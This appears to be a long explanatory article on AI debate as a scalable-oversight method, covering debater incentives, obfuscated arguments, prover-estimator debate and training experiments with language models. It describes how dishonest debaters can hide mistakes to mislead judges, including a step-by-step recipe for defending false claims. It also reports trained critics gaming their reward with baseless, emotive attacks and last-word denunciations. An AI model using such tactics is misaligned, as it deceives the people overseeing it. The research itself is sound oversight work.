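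Another option is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for being unpredictable. The training program reduces the bonus gradually to zero. In the answer game, if the bonus is β times the entropy of a debater's choice, the debater does best to give the true answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/β)).

With q = 0.6 and β = 0.2, each debater picks the favored answer 73% of the time, and 39% of pairs differ. At β = 0.05, those figures are 98% and 3.5%. The bonus keeps the debates going while the model learns, but it rewards bad alternatives as much as good ones. A model that answers in free text might also earn the bonus by rewording the same answer. If the bonus is removed before the debaters can defend the right answer, they may go back to agreeing on a wrong one.

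### Making the debaters differ

The rules can instead require the second debater to give a different answer, for example by letting the first debater win whenever the answers match. The debaters then always have something to contest, but if the first has picked the best answer, the second can only offer a plausible falsehood.

A judge who notices this pattern will start to trust the first debater. If the first answer is right 90% of the time, a judge who ignores the arguments and always sides with the first debater is also right 90% of the time. But both debaters' rewards are then fixed before they say anything, so they learn nothing from the debate. In the prime-counting debate, the first debater could refuse to split its total into smaller ranges, because the judge already believes the total and splitting it would only give the opponent something to attack. As the first debater's answers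 improve, the judge has less reason to check them, and the debater is under less pressure to stay honest.

Pushing both debaters apart, without favouring either, doesn't solve this. If the rule moves both away from the best answer, both are probably wrong.

Hiding the order from the judge works better. One debater still answers first, but the judge sees the two answers in random order and has no reason to trust either in advance. But the debaters know who went first and may try to prove it to the judge. Alice could argue that Bob's answer looks like one he would choose only after seeing hers. If debaters can cite each other's internal activations as evidence, she might be able to prove it. Developers may still want debaters to have that ability because it could expose lies.

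A more elaborate version splits the work among four models. Two give answers, and a coin flip that only they can see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The judge assigns each answer a probability of being correct. The proponent's reward is the probability assigned to its own answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that probability. The other two models argue over the answers without knowing the result of the coin flip, so they cannot reveal it to the judge. This protects the judge's neutrality only as long as the arguing models cannot inspect the answering models.

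Assigning the debaters opposite sides prevents them from agreeing on yes-or-no questions, and the judge still doesn't know beforehand which of them is right. But many questions that look binary are not. The most useful answer may be "it depends", or that the question rests on a mistake, and two debaters restricted to "yes" and "no" may argue about what the question means. Assigning sides also trains a model to defend answers, including false ones, but not to choose good ones.

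Debaters may also argue less well when they are assigned a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), one debater picked a stance and the other had to defend the opposite one throughout. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This helps the judge when copies of a model share a true belief, but when the shared belief is false, it puts the debater assigned to the truth at a disadvantage on the questions where the judge most needs a good objection.

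### Debating unrelated claims

The most radical remedy is to stop requiring both debaters to answer the same question. The program picks two claims, A and B, which may be unrelated, so they are very unlikely to match. Two teams each have a defender and a critic. One team defends A and criticizes B, and the other does the reverse. The judge decides which team did better.

With separate claims, the judge also doesn't have to decide whether two answers are really different. Asked how to irrigate a region, one debater might discuss pumps and water pressure while the other discusses who should pay. Both answers could be right, and it may be unclear whether they compete at all. The judge only has to compare how well each claim stood up to criticism.

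That comparison may be difficult because the two claims can be about unrelated subjects, such as irrigation and medieval history, while two answers to one question at least share a subject. One team may also win just because it drew the easier claim to defend. The teams could swap claims and debate again, as chess programs swap colours and replay an imposed opening, but this doubles the number of debates.

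A model trained this way also learns only to defend and criticise claims, not to answer questions. To get an answer, a user would ask it to defend a claim such as "the first forecast you mention in your defence is the best forecast for tomorrow", so that it has to choose a forecast it can defend. This makes the method harder to use than ordinary debate, where the answer is available before any arguing starts.

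### Two free proposers in practice

Trials with language models in 2026 ran into the predicted problem. When both debaters were free to propose a solution, they often proposed essentially the same one. They then either agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial or irrelevant details. The experimenters got more meaningful disagreement by having one debater propose a solution and the other criticise it.

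In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which both debaters were free to propose their own answers, using existing models without further training. On programming tasks, both copies of GPT-5-mini gave correct solutions in 82% of debates. Two correct programs can differ, but the debaters have little of substance to dispute. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both were correct 44% of the time.

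The judge, the weaker GPT-5-nano, could accept both solutions or reject both. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after consultancy, in which each proposer defended its own program without an opponent. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

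Two proposers can do harm when they share a failure, even if they give different answers. If each proposer is scored only on its own answer, both can also win, so neither gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they abandoned the format for this reason.

### A critic who may agree

They replaced it with a single proposer and a critic that reads the proposer's solution, reasons about it and then chooses whether to agree or disagree. The same model plays both roles, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were competitive programming, logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and olympiad-style mathematics.

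The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table gives the scores for eight combinations of task and models, broken down by what the judge saw.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and one-sided defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
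|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
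| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues report that full debate beat one-sided defence in five of the eight combinations. In one of those, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone, so debate seems only to have undone the harm caused by a one-sided defence. In the other four, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening, and later rebuttals added little.

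Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the programming runs with gpt-oss. The judge had done its own checking in 82% of those that followed a one-sided defence, but in only 31% of those that followed a debate. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was debating cut debate's advantage on programming from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

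A critic that is allowed to agree can also mislead the judge by approving a wrong answer. In the three combinations where debate helped in the original paper, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge was mostly adopting the critic's opinion. The critics mainly erred by approving wrong solutions and rarely invented objections to right ones. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, though questions the critic gets wrong are also likely to be harder. The debater and judge models always came from the same family, so all three participants may have shared the same blind spots.

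In programming debates, the judge occasionally made the opposite mistake, rejecting a solution that the proposer and critic both considered correct on the basis of a counterexample it had worked out wrongly. Its instructions were to be sceptical and do its own checking. Removing them raised its scores when there was no critic and cut debate's advantage for that pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### Is it still a debate?

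A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that a critic who is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading system built from several model calls. The reader wanted tests of adversarial debate, where each side tries to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debate.

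For training, they suggested rewarding one side and penalising the other when the two disagree. Agreement would earn nothing, but both would lose points if they were both wrong. Suppose every reward or penalty is one point, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the proposer is wrong with probability w. Agreeing then earns the critic −w on average, and disagreeing earns w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so the critic does better by objecting whenever w is above one third. Without the penalty for shared mistakes, that threshold would be one half.

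The penalty therefore encourages a critic who has doubts to voice them. But applying it requires knowing when both debaters are wrong. If the judge decides this, two debaters who make the same convincing mistake escape the penalty.

A fully adversarial reward discourages the critic from agreeing that a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and a critic instructed to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. The critic got some reward if a quibble won even one of the judge's eight votes, but none if it conceded and the judge's votes were unanimous. The judge therefore hears objections to almost every solution, right or wrong, and has to assess the content of each one. In preliminary runs, allowing draws worked about as well as training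 without a critic, or worse.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) make objections compulsory but don't reward them, so the model has no incentive to make them weaker. One model answers a question, argues against its own answer even if it looks correct, then rules on the objection and gives a final answer. They call the main danger "trivial agreement", where the objecting role concedes and the exchange adds nothing to the first answer. To prevent this, they hide the reference answer from the model when it objects, so it can't tell when conceding would be safe. They also exclude training questions that the original model answers correctly too rarely or too often.

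When the trained models then faced objections from other models, they abandoned correct answers less often than models trained in more ordinary ways, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B. Removing the content of the objections during training, along with the reward for judging them correctly, reduced the gain by half to two thirds. But Abbasloo and Cheng scored both the answers and the rulings against ground truth, so their method does not show how to train a model when only a fallible judge is available.

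## Can two strong debaters reach a stalemate that the judge cannot break?

Two strong debaters who disagree can still leave the judge unable to decide when both know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could count primes himself, so he always knew which half of Alice's claim to challenge. If he couldn't, he would have to guess, and Alice could split her claim so many times that his guesses would almost never lead to the false part.

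### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, and cites a quick test for non-prime numbers along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it doesn't, and splits this answer into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

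Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so nobody should expect to find the mistake quickly. But they also give a recipe for defending any false claim F in formal logic:

1. Choose a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. Claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true.
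2. Defend "A" with another such statement, B. Claim both "if B, then A" and "if that implication holds, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on B.
3. Split "if A, then F" in the same way, and keep splitting every new claim.

After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one. The debater who built the argument can't identify the false claim either, because which claim is false depends on statements whose truth the debater only guessed at.

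### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in experiments where human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

The early debates exposed simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments.

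As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an argument with a hidden mistake for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. The researchers saw no easy way to find the mistake without checking every step.

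Honest arguments could look much the same. Two of them already had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement at any end point was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

The experiments show that people can build these arguments, but Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than success rates, so we don't know how often the arguments would win. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the mistakes. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to cause confusion.

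### Why equal skill does not help

The 2018 proposal matched the debaters so that Bob could expose any lie Alice could invent. That works when Alice knows what is wrong with her argument, since Bob is a copy of her and will know it too. In an obfuscated argument, neither of them knows where the mistake is. Alice needs only a few plausible guesses to build the argument, but Bob may have to search every step to find the mistake. Making both debaters stronger may not help Bob, because a stronger Alice can choose subclaims that are harder to check.

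Bob can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and almost every step the judge checks is right. Accepting such arguments lets a liar win with them, while rejecting them makes true answers lose when they need a long argument. When each side defends its own answer this way, the judge can do no better than a coin flip. In the answer game, this means q = 0.5, so the debaters have no reason to prefer the truth.

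One reader suggested that Bob could start a new debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed this was the obvious next step, but expected Bob's reasons would often be hard to justify. An expert may distrust an approach to a physics problem only because similar approaches became messy, and a judge without that experience can't check this.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a mistake in it when its conclusion is wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or a wrong conclusion must require many mistakes. Doubly-efficient debate relies on arguments short enough for a debater to write out in full, while a newer method relies on arguments whose conclusions can survive a few mistakes.

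### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a method in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits up the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the answers. The main theorem in the original preprint contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version:

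1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into q subquestions.
4. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subquestions.
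5. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance works out what it implies for the question that Alice split. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier estimate if it is in the direction she named, and loses it if it is in the opposite direction.
6. Alice chooses one subquestion, and the debate continues from step 3 with Bob's estimate for that subquestion.
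7. After d rounds of splitting, the human judge answers the last subquestion. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer, and in which direction.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total, so the game is zero-sum. Later checks count for more. The judge's answer has a weight of 1, and each earlier round has r times the weight of the round after it, where r is less than 1, down to rᵈ⁺¹ for the reward in step 2.

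These rules let Bob use his knowledge that a mistake exists. Suppose that Alice supports a false answer with four claims that must all be true, and that exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a one-quarter probability of being the only false one. His estimates imply that Alice's answer is certainly wrong, even though each claim is 75% likely to be true. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of the claims, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Saying that it is too high also averages zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the mistake is.

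In general, Bob needs estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. To prove that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities and adjust them whenever one of Alice's possible strategies could exploit the difference between the estimates and the true answers. This takes a limited number of adjustments, so Bob can win with a bounded multiple of Alice's computing power. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of subquestions, and going from three to ten raises it by a factor of more than two million. The procedure also uses the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice, and training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

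### When an honest prover can win

An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument meets two conditions, the first of which is stability. A split of the main question into subquestions is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the main answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

Suppose the question is whether most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supportive studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. If an argument instead has q steps that must all be correct, ρ = q. When q is large, Bob can deny a true conclusion while being off by only 1/q about each step, so Alice gains little by pointing out his errors.

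The second condition is that Alice can answer the main question and every subquestion correctly. This prevents an honest prover from splitting an easy question into ones too hard for her.

The method sets r to 1/ρ, which ensures that lying costs Bob more than it gains him. For example, suppose that there are just three studies, that all of them support the drug, and that the majority decides the answer. Two studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ = 1.5 and r = 2/3. With one round of splitting, an honest Alice can expect these rewards:

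| Bob's estimates | First reward | After splitting | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 50% for the drug, then 67% for each study | 0.22 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 50% for the drug, then 100% for each study | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.56 |

In the second row, Bob keeps his estimates consistent by putting all his doubt on pairs of studies being wrong together, and Alice then catches him at the judge's check. In the third row, he switches to the truth and is penalized for the inconsistency.

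If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even though her answer is correct. The method still protects against false answers in that case, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. One objection is that this leaves the original problem unsolved, because the judge still can't tell a long, delicate honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the rules reject both. Mathematical proofs are delicate in this way, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

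### The 1 − 5ε guarantee

The theorem uses a leader-follower equilibrium, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice first commits to the strategy that gives her the highest reward against Bob's best reply, and Bob then chooses that reply. The order matters because the proof constructs Bob's estimates for one fixed version of Alice. To approximate this order in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

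Suppose that stability and Alice's ability to answer the questions each hold on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. Then, at every such equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with a probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The proof compares two payoffs, which are easiest to follow in units of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹:

- By answering honestly, Alice can earn at least 1 − 2ε. The 2ε covers questions where one of the conditions fails.
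- If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, Bob can hold her to 1 − γ + ε. The extra ε allows for small errors in his estimates.
- The theorem also covers approximate equilibria, where each player may fall short of the best payoff by up to ε. This adds another 2ε.

Alice loses γ through wrong answers, and the allowances add up to 5ε. If γ were larger than 5ε, she would do better by switching to honesty, so she would not be at an equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, at least 95% of her answers are therefore correct. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, each condition may fail on only about one question in 25,600.

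The same calculation makes Alice's payoff a test of whether training has worked. In this example, an honest Alice earns about 1/256, or 0.0039, per debate. If only 80% of her answers are correct, Bob can limit her to about 0.0031 plus the allowance for his errors. Because the prover and estimator have different jobs, the prover's payoff can show how often she is right even when nobody knows the correct answers, unlike the rewards in ordinary self-play or the answer game.

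This test requires a Bob who is close to his best reply, since a poorly trained Bob could let a lying Alice get just as high a payoff. The difference in payoff is also small compared with the final check, which can be worth up to 1 in a single debate, so measuring it takes many debates. A low payoff could mean either that the prover is lying or that it can't find a stable argument.

### Choosing subclaims at random

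*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of stable question. Alice splits her claim into subquestions and answers each one. If her conclusion is too sensitive to these answers (ρ is above a fixed limit), she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subquestion at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subquestion. The judge checks the last answer.

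Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive must then be false examples, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false example could change the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so she loses for relying on such a narrow margin.

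Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least one chance in 64, so 190 repeated debates would catch Alice with a probability of about 95%. If she splits each claim into 99, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 end points. These rules also give a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, because they work on each question instead of only on average, and each debater's honest strategy is best whatever the other does.

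The signal in any one debate is still weak. A lying Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest Alice with a stable argument wins them all, so a learner would have to detect the difference between win rates of 98.4% and 100%.

Li and colleagues also prove that, whatever the rules of the debate, any method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. If every claim splits into two that must both be true, as in the formal-logic recipe, then ρ = 2. Ten rounds would need on the order of 1,024 questions, which is no better than checking every end point. Getting past this limit would require a further assumption about how human judgement works, or a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

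### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in two others. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the place of the human judge.

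Guan and Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter model for up to 100 rounds. In every round, they updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's labels. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning once every five rounds, so it received at most about 20 updates. They also penalized changes that moved it far from its original policy.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy on subclaims stayed around 0.6, and its errors fluctuated from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy hardly changed. The larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 rounds and took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed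 to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, in that reinforcement learning may not be able to find the strategies that are optimal in the theory. They argue that small models and an imperfect implementation don't fully explain the results. But in their limitations section they list small models, shallow debates and a lack of supervision over the subclaims as likely contributors, and they describe the judge's rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness.

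The results fit better with the simpler explanation that the models never received a usable training signal. The estimator learned directly from labelled examples, so a conflict between game incentives and reinforcement learning can't explain why it failed to improve. A 1-billion-parameter model may be too weak to judge claims about such long passages. An estimator that keeps answering 0.5 should be easy to exploit, because a prover that can recognise a true subclaim can claim the estimate is too low and gain 0.5 when the judge checks it. The prover never learned to do this. Since its policy barely changed, the experiment shows little about where successful training would lead.

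That the larger models did not improve is some evidence for the structural explanation, but those runs had the same kind of noisy rewards. Kenton and colleagues showed that debate training can work in a different setting with a much more capable model, but their critic argued against whole solutions and did not estimate probabilities for subclaims. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, since their models failed to learn even without deliberately hidden mistakes.

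As of early December 2026, no later experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate directly. Guan and Hou propose first checking that the judge gives consistent labels, then training the estimator on a fixed set of clear subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. They would train both models together and add deep arguments with hidden mistakes only after these steps.

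## Does training debaters against each other make their answers better?

Debate training can improve judge accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct), proposal accuracy (the share of the debaters' own answers that are correct), or both. Proposal accuracy matters more for the finished model, which would normally answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues accept that their critic may even lie during training, as long as the proposer learns to give correct and aligned answers.

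The first experiments with language models measured only judge accuracy. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters had no answers of their own to score.

### Debates between finished models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a science-fiction story and a question about it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to make the debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most convincing one.

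After a debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without help, models were right 48% of the time and humans 60%. In consultancy, where a single adviser defends a randomly assigned answer, the figures were 54% and 78%.

In debates between copies of one model, judge accuracy, which is q in the answer game, rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. The debaters stayed evenly matched while the judge's verdicts became more informative. In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the quotation checker, since without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

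In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, and it beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. When everyone had the same information, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only questions.

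The 2024 study also estimated what would happen if one debater chose its own side, by picking out the debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. In debate, the judge was somewhat worse than in consultancy at accepting correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Rewards from debate should therefore be less likely than rewards from consultancy to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

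Judges did no better when debates ran for three rounds instead of one, or when each debater used the best of four arguments. Kenton and colleagues considered both results mildly discouraging for training, since picking the best argument is a rough substitute for training debaters. They hoped actual training would raise both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task.

### Self-play training with assigned sides

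In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of story questions. Their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave a probability for each answer.

In each practice debate, the model argued against a copy of itself. On each of the learner's turns, the program sampled two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. Training then made the speech that left the judge more confident in the learner's answer more likely relative to the other. This gives a training signal even when the two sides are perfectly matched, because it compares two ways of defending the same answer, regardless of which side wins.

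Over the course of self-play, the model's win rate against its other saved versions rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the model rose by four percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a single adviser to persuade the judge. The judge accepted the adviser's assigned answer 36% of the time before this training and about 50% of the time after it, but became no more accurate.

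The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little to this difference. The judge was right in 77% of debates, averaged over training, and in 75% of cases where it read speeches from two advisers who had not seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to reply, as in debates with two. Most of the benefit came from letting the judge compare the two sides' arguments.

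Having an opponent during training may still have encouraged better arguments. After training, the debater quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself more. The debater's success with its own judge also correlated strongly (0.98) with its success with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For the adviser, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that it had learned tricks specific to the judge it trained with.

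### Better proposals despite worse verdicts

In a set of 2026 training runs, the debaters chose their own answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. A longer version added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final speech by the critic. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B itself.

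The researchers compared debate with two training methods without a critic. One rewarded the proposer when its answer matched the known solution, which they expected to set an upper limit on performance. The other rewarded it for convincing the judge, which they expected to do worst.

Proposal accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate scored between the two comparison runs, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the curves were too close to rank. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

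Meanwhile, the critics learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not they had found a mistake. In the longer version, they learned to agree with the proposal at first and denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge in this version became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals, but the proposals kept improving.

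This is possible because the proposer's training signal depends on how verdicts differ between right and wrong proposals, and not on how many proposals the judge accepts. Suppose that an accepted proposal earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The judge accepts correct proposals with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the model answers correctly with probability p, controlled by a single softmax weight as in the earlier examples, the average push towards correct answers is

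p(1 − p)(a − b).

The table gives invented figures for a model that is right 80% of the time, before and after the critic learns to make unfounded attacks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts correct proposals | 90% | 20% |
| Judge accepts wrong proposals | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 35% |
| Average push towards correct answers | 0.080 | 0.024 |

The later judge is less accurate than a coin flip, but training still favours correct answers because the judge is four times as likely to accept a correct answer as an incorrect one. The baseline falls as the judge rejects more proposals. Once it accepts only 17% of proposals, a rejection has an advantage of −0.17 and an acceptance +0.83. The few accepted proposals therefore have a large effect, and most of them are correct.

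The training signal disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects right and wrong proposals equally often. It reverses if the critic's tricks work better against correct proposals than wrong ones. In both cases, the critic might just win more often, so its win rate alone would not be enough to detect the problem.

These runs are weak evidence that debate training is better than the alternatives. Each plotted curve comes from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. They also had no run with an untrained critic, so they could not tell whether training the critic had helped. Kenton and colleagues, who did their own training runs at about the same time, think Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered the problems before training. They suspect this is why the researchers limited its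 reasoning to 768 tokens.

The researchers blamed the unfounded criticism on the rules, because the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. They suggested penalizing the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. When a program can check specific claims, another option is to make the critic name a test that the answer should fail and reward the critic only if the answer does fail.

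### Does the critic have to improve too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied in 2026 whether a critic needs to improve along with the proposer. It trained neither of them and instead used best-of-n sampling, which favours highly rewarded behaviour much as training does. The procedure was:

1. A model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
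3. To imitate a trained critic, the program favours the critiques that lower the judge's score the most. This gives each solution a new average score.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, the program favours the solutions with the highest average scores.
5. The researchers check how often the chosen solution is correct.

The strength of each imitation depends on n, the number of attempts from which the program picks the best. If it ranks N solutions from worst to best, it chooses the one in position r with probability

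(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. Raising n can therefore strengthen the proposer, the critic or both without generating new text. Some debates also had a rebuttal, with 20 versions for each critique, which brought the total to more than 52,000 pieces of text per question, at a cost of about $500.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

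Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, it made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic prevented this decline and raised accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt results on the proofs. Giving the proposer as many extra reasoning tokens as the debate used worked less well than debate on the programming questions and puzzles but better on the proofs.

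An ordinary critic, told to attack the solution and never to concede, provided nearly all of the benefit. Strengthening the critic made almost no further difference to proposal accuracy on any of the three sets. If the same is true in training, the critic only has to give the judge useful information about each solution. It doesn't have to improve as fast as the proposer, so developers could skip the difficult work of keeping two learners balanced.

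Results varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critic did help, mainly by finding an input on which the program failed. One question asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that failed to refute the formula, but no chance after one that tested it on a network with two arms of length one.

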